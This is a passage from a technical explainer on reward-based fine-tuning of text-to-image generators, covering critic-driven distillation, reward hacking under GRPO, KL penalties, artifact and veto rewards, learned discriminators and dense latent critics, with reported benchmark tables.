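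Unrequested scenery can eventually damage the requested content too. Under the sunset critic, the cross-author pair lowered Stable Diffusion's score below its starting point. A critic that favoured vintage film lowered it further, to 11.4. Many of the pictures became distant, grainy meadows in which the requested objects were smaller or missing.

The ordinary critic also changed the style of the pictures, though less. Before training, 62% of Stable Diffusion's pictures had plain backgrounds. When the critic had no instruction about style, the share fell to 48% with ordinary distillation and 50% with the cross-author pair. Telling the critic not to add details kept the backgrounds plain under ordinary distillation, but the score rose only from 19.6 to 20.1.

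### Two prompts that differ only in the error

Hindsight Twins keeps the critic's scenery but cancels its effect. The critic writes its new prompt with a blank where the error belongs, and the program fills the blank once with "four brown monkeys" and once with "three brown monkeys". The student then learns the target

$$v^\star = v(c) + 2\lambda t\,[v(r) - v(r')]$$

where *t* is the noise level and λ sets the strength of the correction. The log and the sunset appear in both prompts, so subtracting one prediction from the other removes most of their influence. The factor *t* gives the correction more weight at high noise, while the layout can still change. If the picture was already right, the target is just *v*(*c*), the teacher's normal response to the user's prompt.

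The text encoder processes the words of a prompt together, so changing "four" to "three" also slightly changes how it represents "sunset". Li and colleagues correct for this by copying the representations of the shared words from one prompt to the other. In a test on FLUX.2-klein with the sunset critic, this step raised the share of pictures with plain backgrounds from 15% to 62%.

The results below are for the ordinary critic. They use GenEval 2 prompts that the generators hadn't trained on, except in the last column, which comes from the original GenEval benchmark.

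| Generator | Qwen grader | InternVL grader | GenEval's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 45.3 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 73.9 → 77.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 67.3 → 74.1 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 76.4 → 77.5 |

Three different graders agree, so the gains are unlikely to come from a quirk of the Qwen models. The gains on FLUX.2-klein are small, and the cross-author pair did better there at this stage, scoring 27.3 with the Qwen grader. After twice as many rounds, Hindsight Twins led by 31.4 to 29.3. In a longer run on Qwen-Image-2512, the cross-author pair's score fell from 48.4 after six rounds to 42.9 after twelve, while Hindsight Twins stayed at about 54. Each round's teacher is based on the previous student, so any scenery left in the target can build up.

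Li and colleagues also tested their explanation directly by putting some of the scenery back into the target. When they added a quarter of the amount in the cross-author pair, 95% of Stable Diffusion's pictures under the sunset critic were sunsets, and the score fell from 30.2 to 28.2. This is good evidence that the scenery term caused the habit.

However, Hindsight Twins with the ordinary critic raised the share of plain backgrounds in Stable Diffusion's pictures from 62% to 76%, and to 83% after nine rounds. Li and colleagues describe this as preserving clean backgrounds, but no prompt called for the change, and someone who prefers varied scenes could reasonably count it as an unmeasured loss.

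### How much of this applies to rewards?

In the sunset test, the generator was copying a teacher whose prompt explicitly described a sunset, so it learned what the training target contained. This isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because the generator wasn't trying out pictures and keeping those that scored well.

The critic would probably have passed very little of its sunset bias to the generator if it had only been used to score pictures. The extra instruction changed the wording of its corrections but left 99.2% of its answers to the GenEval 2 questions the same, so a reward based on those answers would have been almost identical with or without the instruction. Li and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

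An overall rating lets the judge's preferences affect the reward more. Suppose a judge consistently rates pictures with sunsets higher, and 2.2% of a generator's pictures show one. If sunsets are equally likely for every prompt, about 41% of groups of 24 pictures will contain at least one. Reinforcement learning could then make sunsets more common, though probably more slowly than distillation, whose target includes them from the start.

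To test the effect of wrong corrections, Li and colleagues replaced half of the critic's corrections with ones written for other prompts. The score for Hindsight Twins fell only from 30.9 to 28.4, and sunsets did not increase. The unrelated mistakes largely cancelled out, whereas the sunset habit pushed every picture in the same direction. When a judge is used as a reward, its consistent preferences may likewise do more harm than its occasional errors.

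*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows a generator trained to maximise a score adding something the prompt didn't request. The prompt asked for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. The generator, trained on HPSv3, a model of human preference, added a person to the scene, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score.

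## Why does picture quality fall while the score rises?

Suppose a generator draws four pictures for the prompt "a photo of four giraffes". Two show four giraffes and two show three, so the graded detector reward is 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.75. In one of the four-giraffe pictures the animals have smeared coats and five legs each, but the detector still finds four giraffes. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.125, which gives these advantages:

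| Picture | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Four giraffes, well drawn | 1 | +1 |
| Four giraffes, badly distorted | 1 | +1 |
| Three giraffes, well drawn | 0.75 | −1 |
| Three giraffes, well drawn | 0.75 | −1 |

Even though the detector has counted correctly every time, the update reinforces the distorted picture just as strongly as the good one and pushes the policy away from two well-drawn pictures.

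### From indifference to decline

One such group does little harm. In the next group, the distorted picture may show three giraffes, and then the update makes distortion less likely. If distortion is unrelated to the count, these effects cancel on average, but not exactly. In a group of 24 pictures, a feature unrelated to the score typically has a chance correlation of around 0.2 with it, so every update also moves the policy a little in directions unrelated to counting.

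The generator's original training corrected such movements by comparing its predictions with real pictures. The reinforcement learning described here uses no real pictures, so the movements can add up over hundreds or thousands of updates. There are many more ways to draw a giraffe badly than well, so accidental changes will probably make the pictures worse.

Flow-GRPO shows that the training signal depends little on picture quality. To save time, Liu and colleagues generated the training pictures in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which shifted the colours and blurred fine detail. The policy still reached the same final reward, more than four times faster, because each advantage only compares a picture with others in its group.

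Quality can fall faster if something that makes a picture worse also makes its objects easier to detect. Suppose half the pictures for a prompt have plain backgrounds and half have busy ones, and the detector accepts 90% of the plain pictures and 70% of the busy ones. Under pass-or-fail scoring, the plain pictures have an average advantage of +0.25 and the busy ones −0.25. The pushes no longer cancel, so each update tends to make plain backgrounds more common. This happens whether the detector misses animals in busy scenes or the generator draws them less accurately there.

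In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) examined a policy trained without a KL penalty. In the early denoising steps, which settle the layout, the policy drew the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, but left out most of their surroundings. In the late steps it could no longer refine detail, so the finished pictures contained leftover noise. During OCR training, the lettering took up more and more of the picture, presumably because large letters are easier to read.

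### The same score with and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues ran both their GenEval and their OCR training with and without a KL penalty. They measured quality on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories, separate from the training prompts. UnifiedReward, the last measure in the table, is a vision-language model trained to score pictures.

| Measure | Before | GenEval, no penalty | GenEval, penalty | OCR, no penalty | OCR, penalty |
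|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the trained task | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 | 5.13 | 5.32 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.16 | 22.37 | 21.79 | 22.44 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 2.94 | 3.51 | 3.15 | 3.42 |

Without the penalty, all five quality and preference measures fell in both runs. With the penalty, DeQA stayed within 0.06 points of its starting value, the aesthetic score fell slightly, and the other three rose. Scores on the trained tasks were almost identical with or without it, so a generator can score 0.95 on GenEval without the heavy loss of quality seen in the unpenalised run.

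At each drawing step, the penalty grows with the squared difference between the two models' predictions, whether or not the reward registers that difference:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \propto \lVert v_\theta(x_t, t) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the prediction of the policy being trained and $v_{\text{ref}}$ is that of the original policy. Training can preserve a change that raises the reward enough to offset its penalty, but a change that adds no reward only incurs the penalty.

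Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of such training. If $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that the original model draws picture *x*, *r*(*x*) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal policy draws *x* with probability

$$p^\star(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

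Two pictures with the same reward have the same exponential factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. If the original model draws nine clean pictures of four giraffes for every distorted one, and all of them get the same reward, the ideal policy keeps that ratio. The penalty prevents the ratio from getting worse but can't improve it.

The formula also limits the drift towards plain backgrounds, which has no such limit without a penalty. Even if the reward is so strong that only accepted pictures remain, the plain share in the earlier example rises only from 50% to 56%, because 90% of the plain pictures and 70% of the others are accepted.

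Real training only approximates this ideal. Liu and colleagues note that the penalty lengthens training and doesn't prevent all reward hacking. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* also reports that adding the penalty to Flow-GRPO slows learning considerably on the OCR task. Liu and colleagues show that the penalised run eventually reaches the same high reward as the unpenalised run, so the penalty does more than stop training early.

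Passaro and colleagues point out that the KL penalty controls the finished pictures only indirectly, because it compares predictions made while generating them. They added a reward term based on the set of finished pictures. In one comparison, their policy and one trained with only the KL penalty both scored 0.95 on GenEval, but theirs produced pictures that were 9% more varied for each prompt. The largest gain in variety across GenEval and OCR training was 29%. So some of the variety that policies lose even with a KL penalty is also avoidable.

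It also matters which model the policy is kept close to during training. Some faster methods use a copy of the policy that changes as training proceeds. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, warn that if this copy follows the policy too closely, the policy can keep drifting, which amplifies reward hacking. They add a second penalty meant to keep the policy close to the original model.

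### Is the reward the only cause?

Wang and colleagues repeated the training without a penalty and got a similar decline. They combined three measures of quality and preference into one number, set at 1.00 for the original Stable Diffusion model. It fell to 0.84 after GenEval training and to 0.88 after OCR training. The OCR reward, which scores lettering, also made the model worse at drawing objects, another part of following the prompt. Its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

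Wang and colleagues blame the update rule as well as the reward. GRPO is supposed to cut off updates that would make a drawing step much more probable than before. It checks whether the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one exceeds an upper limit, but in flow models this ratio is systematically too low. In their measurements, updates in favour of high-scoring pictures never reached the limit, so GRPO never cut them off.

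Wang and colleagues' corrected version, still without a KL penalty, reached about the same task scores with better picture quality. After GenEval training, its quality number was 0.89, compared with 0.84 for the uncorrected version. After OCR training, it was 0.99, compared with 0.88. The corrected version therefore recovered nearly all of the quality lost in OCR training but less than a third of that lost in GenEval training. People who compared 100 pairs of pictures also clearly preferred the corrected version's picture quality. The correction may not account for all of the improvement, because they also cut the learning rate to a third.

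### Detector and yes/no rewards on Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues studied Janus-Pro, a different kind of generator that produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. The bias in the update rule comes from the random noise that flow models add at each step, so it shouldn't affect Janus-Pro.

They trained the version with one billion parameters for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

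- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for whatever objects a text names
- ORM, the yes/no model from the T2I-R1 training method
- HPS, a model of human preference
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

The eight scores tracked during training included DeQA, the aesthetic score, PickScore and VQAScore. Each policy improved mainly on scores similar to its own reward. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised that reward, while HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for matching the prompt, and its measurements began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains.

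None of the policies trained on VQAScore, which measures faithfulness to the prompt, and it did not rise consistently under any reward. Flow-GRPO's gains on GenEval, by contrast, carried over to a second detector. Hong and colleagues' policies may have learned less about following prompts than their training scores suggest, though VQAScore also measures fine detail poorly.

The pictures changed in ways that fit the rewards. HPS training produced vivid, oversaturated colours. Grounding DINO and ORM training produced simpler scenes with centred objects. Hong and colleagues describe these scenes on their conference poster as flatter, less varied and less realistic. Under all four rewards, they found misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and merged figures, such as a human body with a bear's head.

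Hong and colleagues call these artifacts a universal failure of the rewards, but they do not report how many artifacts appeared before and after training. Their artifact score, described below, did not meaningfully improve during training under any of the rewards. This is good evidence that the rewards failed to remove artifacts, but weaker evidence that the rewards caused them, because a small generator like this one probably draws many malformed objects even before training.

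### Clean and malformed pictures side by side

The pairs of clean and defective pictures on which DeQA and the aesthetic score did badly also show whether the training rewards respond to artifacts. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs, with both pictures in each pair made for the same prompt. A reward received 1 point for scoring the clean picture higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for scoring the defective one higher.

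| Reward | Clean higher | Tie | Malformed higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Grounding DINO and ORM gave both pictures the same score in more than 70% of the pairs. If two such pictures were in the same training group, they would have identical advantages, like the two pictures of four giraffes. When the scores differed, the clean picture scored higher about three times out of four. The main weakness of these rewards on this test is therefore that artifacts usually leave the score unchanged, rather than raising it.

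A reward can, however, favor a malformed picture over a clean one. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", Grounding DINO scored both pictures 0.9, while ORM scored the clean one 0.60 and the malformed one 1.0. Training on ORM would have reinforced the malformed picture. Hong and colleagues selected the pairs by hand, so the test doesn't show how often this happens in training.

### A reward for avoiding artifacts

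ArtifactReward, the best performer in that test, is Hong and colleagues' own addition. It asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains artifacts and uses the probability of "no":

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

The researchers changed only the question they gave the model. They began with a short, ungrammatical question about unrealistic artifacts and a set of about 200 labelled pictures. An automatic procedure then found the pictures the model misjudged, used a language model to work out why, generated revised questions and kept the ones that worked best. The final question covers irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

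The accuracy of 0.80 may be somewhat too high. Hong and colleagues don't say that they kept the 202 test pairs separate from the pictures used to tune the question, so the two sets may overlap. Any resulting error is probably small, since a few sentences of instructions can't store the details of 200 pictures. But choosing the best of many questions still favours ones that happen to suit the pictures used for tuning.

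The training results don't depend on that test. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards, and to T2I-R1's mixture of rewards, when training generators with one and seven billion parameters. The table shows GPT-4o's realism ratings on the WISE benchmark.

| Training reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
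| None | 0.355 | | 0.547 | |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 mixture | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

Realism rose in all ten comparisons, by between 5 and 19 points. Images also matched the prompt better in nine of the ten, so the policies didn't gain realism by ignoring the prompt. Aesthetic ratings fell wherever the reward included HPS. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour.

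GPT-4o is a different model from the one behind ArtifactReward, but it did little better than chance in Parthasarathy and colleagues' anatomy test. So some of the improvement in its ratings may come from more natural colour and lighting. Human ratings of the trained generators' pictures would have settled this, but Hong and colleagues report none.

### When quality measures disagree

Realism doesn't always fall. In the same table, training on Grounding DINO alone raised the smaller generator's realism from 0.355 to 0.410 but lowered the larger one's from 0.547 to 0.517. Hong and colleagues' other benchmarks don't settle whether picture quality falls. LMM4LMM uses specially trained judges to rate clarity, authenticity and appearance together as "perception". EvalAlign rates how true to life a picture's content is.

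| Measure after Grounding DINO training | 1B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| WISE realism | 0.355 → 0.410 | 0.547 → 0.517 |
| WISE aesthetics | 0.379 → 0.440 | 0.553 → 0.544 |
| LMM4LMM perception | 0.406 → 0.423 | 0.439 → 0.442 |
| EvalAlign | 0.764 → 0.783 | 0.869 → 0.896 |

Six of the eight comparisons show an improvement, but DeQA, HPS and the aesthetic score all fell in the training curves for the smaller generator.

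One possible explanation is that the smaller generator had more room to improve. If it often failed to draw a recognisable bear, a detector reward would help it do so, and a judge might rate the result as more realistic. The larger generator could already draw a bear, so it had less room to improve and more quality to lose. Another possible explanation is that judges give higher marks for realism when a picture matches its prompt. That might account for the smaller generator, whose match to the prompt also improved, but not for the larger one, whose match improved slightly while its realism fell. The changes of one to three points may also be noise, since Hong and colleagues give no margins of error. The EvalAlign figures need extra caution, because the larger generator's scores are identical to four decimal places with Grounding DINO alone and with Grounding DINO plus HPS, which looks like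 a copying error.

The measures also respond to different aspects of picture quality. *AsyncDiff* (2025) reports that some common scorers give higher scores for extra local detail but are fairly insensitive to faint noise and subtle artifacts. DeQA is meant to detect such low-level damage, but it did no better than chance on Hong and colleagues' malformed pictures. After HPS training, the larger generator's aesthetic rating on WISE rose from 0.553 to 0.653 while its realism rating fell from 0.547 to 0.475, so whether its pictures improved depends on which of the two qualities the user wanted.

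The evidence that quality fell is therefore much stronger for Flow-GRPO without a penalty than for Janus-Pro trained on a detector. In the Flow-GRPO runs, five different measures fell together, and Wang and colleagues found a similar drop when they repeated the training. For Janus-Pro, the evidence supports only the claim that detector training made scenes simpler and left malformed objects uncorrected.

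The KL penalty's success needs a similar qualification. A DeQA score of 4.01 shows that textures and fine detail survived, but a picture of a giraffe with five legs could easily score well on DeQA. ImageReward, which was better at detecting malformed pictures, rose from 0.87 to 1.03 in the penalised GenEval run. This is mildly reassuring, but ImageReward also rewards matching the prompt, which had improved.

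None of these measures can detect a loss of variety, because each scores one picture at a time. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, all five quality and preference measures rose. But the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results.

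## Which added checks close the gaps?

Training on a faithfulness reward alone can make a generator worse. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using only the fraction of checklist questions answered "yes" as the reward. Another vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the trained model's pictures with the original's on 1,000 prompts from real users. The trained model won 37% of the comparisons. In the published examples, its pictures had washed-out detail and lacked some of the requested style and scenery.

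Adding a reward for human preference raised the win rate to 59%, but the policy also began inserting extra objects. One prompt asked for children's toys appearing only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the policy put a solid wooden horse on the table as well. Ban and colleagues suggest that the extra objects make the requested ones easier to recognise.

They therefore added questions about what should be absent, such as whether the picture is free of prominent objects the prompt didn't request. When they applied to every prompt, the policy also removed harmless background detail, in one case leaving a flat white field. Limiting these questions to the about 3,100 of 10,000 training prompts that call for strict adherence raised the win rate from 60% to 64%.

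### Checks for exploits that people have already found

TextPecker's structural score and Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward each penalise a kind of defect that the researchers chose in advance. Ban and colleagues instead examined 205 of their trained model's failures to find the defects that training had produced. Two faults recurred. The model added unrequested, garbled text, for example on a napkin, and it drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt specified a storybook illustration.

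One picture is enough to detect garbled text, because such text is wrong whatever else the picture shows. A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, checks whether the picture is free of misspelt or meaningless lettering and unintended repetition.

A single picture doesn't show whether training has increased photorealism, so this check also needs a picture generated from the same prompt by the frozen base model. Qwen3.6-27B compares the two pictures to pick the more photorealistic one, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped to reduce position bias. The check applies only to prompts that specify a non-photographic style. It detects only drift from the base model, so if the base model already draws the storybook too photographically, the check won't catch the policy doing the same.

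### A veto instead of a bonus

Ban and colleagues first put the preference, faithfulness and absence scores on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If $z_{\text{pref}}$ is a picture's standardised preference score and *v* is 1 when a detector finds a fault, the program replaces the preference score with

$$\bar{z}_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}}, 0)$$

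If a picture contains garbled text, a preference score of +1.2 drops to 0, while a score of −0.5 stays the same. A picture without garbled text gets no bonus. The program then adds the faithfulness and absence scores with equal weight.

The alternative is to add a reward for passing the detectors. The table shows how often each version beat the original model in Gemini's evaluations, with either Ban and colleagues' own model or PickScore as the preference reward.

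| Use of the two detectors | Own preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Points for passing | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto on every prompt | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| Veto only where the fault matters | 63.5% | 57.1% |

Giving the policy points for passing the detector checks did serious damage, probably because it could earn them without making a better picture. Using the detectors as a veto avoided that damage but didn't beat training without detectors. With the veto, the share of the policy's wins that came from clean lettering rose from 3% to 9%, but clear losses to the original model also rose, from 204 prompts to 234.

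The best version averaged the weights of two models, one trained with detectors and one without, and won 66.0% of comparisons. Ban and colleagues also entered some of their models in Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two pictures without knowing which system made them. The original model scored 1,133, the version without detectors 1,190 and the averaged version 1,202. If these scores work like chess ratings, the averaged version's 69-point lead over the original means it would win about 60% of direct comparisons between them.

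Most of that gain came before the detectors were added, and the last 12 points are within the margin of error of about 13. The version trained with detectors has no human score of its own, and every result comes from a single training run. The human votes are therefore good evidence for combining preference, faithfulness and absence rewards, but weak evidence for adding the detectors.

The detectors mainly address unmeasured losses, and only the two that Ban and colleagues had noticed. The veto doesn't change the faithfulness score, so a picture in which a brown sack passes for a fourth monkey still gets full credit for the count. The extra computing is moderate. Each picture needs one more question about lettering, sometimes two more about style, and the base model's pictures for comparison. The human audit probably takes more effort, because another generator may develop different faults.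 When Ban and colleagues trained a second model, Ideogram 4, they found that training could badly damage its lettering, so they added an OCR reward to prevent this.

### A discriminator that learns alongside the policy

A check that keeps learning could respond to faults that nobody has listed. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, train a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the policy's pictures from good reference pictures. Their references come from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator than the Stable Diffusion 3 model they train. Each round works as follows:

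1. The policy draws 16 pictures for a prompt.
2. The discriminator scores them, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages and updates the policy.
3. The discriminator trains on the policy's pictures as bad examples and the reference pictures as good ones.

If $R(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that picture *x* is a reference, its training minimises

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\log R(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log(1 - R(x))]$$

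Suppose the policy starts producing smeared fur because it scores well. The discriminator then trains on those pictures as bad examples, and since the reference images have no smeared fur, the score for smeared fur should fall. With a fixed reward, it would stay high.

Mao and colleagues tried two main kinds of discriminator. The first was PickScore, whose last two layers they retrained whenever the policy's pictures scored higher on average than the references. The second added a small classifier to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model that they kept frozen. The classifier scored the whole picture (weight 0.7) and a random selection of patches (weight 0.3), so that both composition and fine texture counted. They updated the classifier ten times for each update of the policy.

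Their OCR result used neither discriminator. A text recogniser's score comes from a fixed rule, which this kind of training can't adjust, so they combined it with a fixed measure of similarity to a reference picture:

$$R = \lambda\,R_{\text{OCR}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}(x, x_{\text{ref}})$$

OCR accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, the same as with Flow-GRPO, and human evaluators preferred the aesthetics of the new pictures to Flow-GRPO's in 85.3% of comparisons. Rewarding resemblance to good pictures evidently restored much of the visual quality lost in OCR training. But this experiment doesn't show whether a discriminator resists exploitation.

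The comparison may also overstate the method's advantage. The Flow-GRPO baseline apparently had no KL penalty, because Mao and colleagues list a version with the penalty separately, with an accuracy of only 0.80. The original Flow-GRPO experiments, on the related Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, reached 0.92 with a penalty and little loss of quality. A baseline with a well-tuned penalty might therefore have come much closer to the method's results.

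Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains. Their OCR-trained model still lost slightly to the untrained Stable Diffusion 3 on aesthetics, and the version with the retrained PickScore lost to it on picture quality. They therefore used the DINOv2 discriminator as the only reward. People preferred that model's aesthetics to the original's 72.4% of the time. Its OCR accuracy also rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and its GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69, perhaps because legible letters and well-formed objects help distinguish the reference images from generated ones.

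The DINOv2 discriminator doesn't receive the prompt, so it can score a flawless picture of three monkeys as highly as one of four, whichever number the prompt requested. It addresses losses that the reward doesn't measure, but offers little direct protection against images that wrongly pass the prompt check.

### What stops the policy from fooling the discriminator?

The main protection is that the discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest pictures. In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training FLUX.1-dev towards 13,000 pictures from a stronger Google model. With a fixed reward model, the policy's score on UniGen-Bench, a test of prompt following, reached 59.8 after 50 steps but fell to 58.0 by step 400, even though the reward had risen. With a discriminator that kept learning, the score was 62.2 at step 400 and 63.4 at step 800.

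That protection has limits. Ma and colleagues' most stable version followed the discriminator's gradients and was still improving at step 2,000, but a version that used only its scores, as GRPO does, collapsed after about 450 steps. Mao and colleagues trained with scores alone for about 1,000 steps and report no such collapse, though the two set-ups differ in many ways.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *CoRe* that a discriminator trained only to separate real from generated examples may rely on traces unrelated to quality. When they trained a video generator against a reward model that kept learning, the share of videos with clear motion rose from 68% to between 84% and 90%, then fell below 20%. The generator had started to produce almost still videos, which score well on frame-to-frame consistency.

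Su and colleagues reduced the problem in three ways. They added real but low-quality videos to the reward model's training, so looking real was no longer enough for a high score. They stopped rewarding the generator once its video scored as high as a real one for the same prompt, and they pulled its internal features towards those of good real videos. With these changes, more than 80% of the generated videos still had clear motion at step 600. Their generator followed the reward's gradients, so it may have found exploits faster than a GRPO policy would.

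Mao and colleagues' method has no poor reference pictures and no such cap. They report in an appendix that the policy's pictures scored higher than the references throughout training. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat this as a sign of potential reward hacking. In the human comparisons, the policy's pictures were still better than the original model's, but these comparisons don't show what would happen in a longer run.

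The choice of references matters as much as the discriminator. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw anime. Other features common to the references, such as sunset lighting or plain backgrounds, would presumably spread in the same way. The discriminator can in principle detect a new exploit that makes the policy's pictures look different from the references. This method requires training a second model and collecting a set of good pictures, though 200 worked about as well as 1,000 in one test.

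### A critic trained on nearly correct prompts

*Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models* (Khan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses false passes more directly. Its reward model, DeFlowCritic, learns from good pictures paired with prompts that are slightly or badly wrong.

GPT-Image-1.5 generated the pictures from prompts about counts, colours and positions. The researchers checked them by hand and removed 25–30% for errors, visible artifacts or unwanted styles, which left 5,007 for training. For each picture, a program wrote four to seven wrong prompts by changing parts of the correct one, much as Hindsight Twins changes only the incorrect phrase. Fixed rules gave each wrong prompt a score.

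| Picture shows | Wrong prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four trains | Three trains | 0.75 |
| Four trains | One train | 0.25 |
| An orange oven | A blue oven | 0.50 |
| A yellow broccoli and a red tennis racket | A purple broccoli and a red tennis racket | 0.75 |
| A fork above a cow | A fork left of a cow | 0.50 |
| A fork above a cow | A hair drier above a potted plant | 0 |

The correct prompt has a score of 1. If *y* is the assigned score and *s* the critic's prediction, the main part of the training loss is

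$$L = -\,y\log s - (1-y)\log(1-s)$$

which is lowest when *s* equals *y*. A second term penalises the critic for ranking a worse prompt above a better one. These graded labels matter. When every wrong prompt had a label of 0, the critic put pairs of prompts for the same picture in the right order 74% of the time, compared with 99% when it learned the graded scores.

The critic is an adapted copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so it can judge a picture that still contains a lot of noise. With 60% noise, it ranked the correct prompt above all the wrong ones for 97% of test pictures, compared with 85% for the vision-language model Qwen-3-VL after training on the same data. At 78% noise, the figures were 91% and 67%.

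Flow-GRPO gives every drawing step the same advantage, based on the finished picture. Khan and colleagues instead calculate a separate advantage for each step from the critic's scores for the group's unfinished pictures. If a picture is on course to show four monkeys but loses one halfway through, the early steps can still receive credit. Pictures at the noisiest steps are hard to judge, so the program first removes some noise without adding randomness, then scores the clearer version.

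### Better pictures without quality labels

Khan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's prompts and tested it on GenEval 2 and T2I-CompBench++. Their fast set-up drops both the KL penalty and guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on the picture. Quality in the table is the score from HPSv3, the model of human preference.

| Training | GenEval 2: faithfulness | Quality | T2I-CompBench++: faithfulness | Quality |
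|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 6.66 | 52.4 | 7.76 |
| GenEval reward, KL penalty | 23.4 | 7.13 | 59.4 | 9.26 |
| GenEval reward, fast | 22.7 | 4.45 | 58.6 | 5.71 |
| GenEval and aesthetic rewards, fast | 12.5 | 6.89 | 55.2 | 8.72 |
| DeFlowCritic, fast | 21.4 | 8.07 | 59.4 | 10.34 |

Without the penalty, the GenEval reward lowered quality on both benchmarks. Under the same conditions, DeFlowCritic raised quality, while its faithfulness score was slightly lower on GenEval 2 and about the same on T2I-CompBench++. Adding an aesthetic reward restored some quality but greatly reduced faithfulness.

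The critic affected picture quality even though its training included no bad pictures, apparently because it had learned to give higher scores to pictures that resemble its clean training examples, much as Mao and colleagues' discriminator does. Khan and colleagues collected 200 pictures from each of three sources, all of which a vision-language model had judged to match their prompts. The critic's average score was 0.97 for the GPT-Image-1.5 references, 0.96 for the trained policy's pictures and 0.82 for the original model's.

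Nearly correct prompts are a cheap way to teach a critic faithfulness to the prompt. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic similar to DeFlowCritic on about 800,000 human preferences between pictures. In Khan and colleagues' comparison, a policy trained with that critic scored 68 on the original GenEval, while one trained with DeFlowCritic scored 91. Their HPSv3 scores were almost the same. DeFlowCritic had an advantage on GenEval because its training prompts follow the benchmark's structure.

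Training the critic took about eight hours on one H100 GPU, and training the policy took about 90 GPU-hours. That is roughly a tenth of the time ordinary Flow-GRPO takes. The critic doesn't explain the saving, because the fast set-up was just as quick with the GenEval reward. The same critic worked for the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 model, whose GenEval 2 score rose from 19.1 to 25.8. FLUX.1-dev represents images differently internally, so it needed a new critic, which took about five hours to train.

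The evidence is weaker on quality than on faithfulness. It comes from automatic scorers, with no human comparison of the trained models and no error bars. *AutoRubric-T2I* showed that HPSv3 can overlook unrequested additions, so a rise in its score doesn't rule out new faults.

DeFlowCritic also stays frozen while the policy trains, so it can't learn from a new exploit as a discriminator can. Su and colleagues tested a frozen reward model for video that also scored unfinished results. Over 1,000 steps, its score kept rising while the share of videos with clear motion fell from 68% to 28%. Khan and colleagues tested their critic on 200 unfamiliar prompts written by users, and it ranked the correct one first about 89% of the time. But GPT-Image-1.5 generated the test images too, and none came from a policy that had learned to raise the critic's score.

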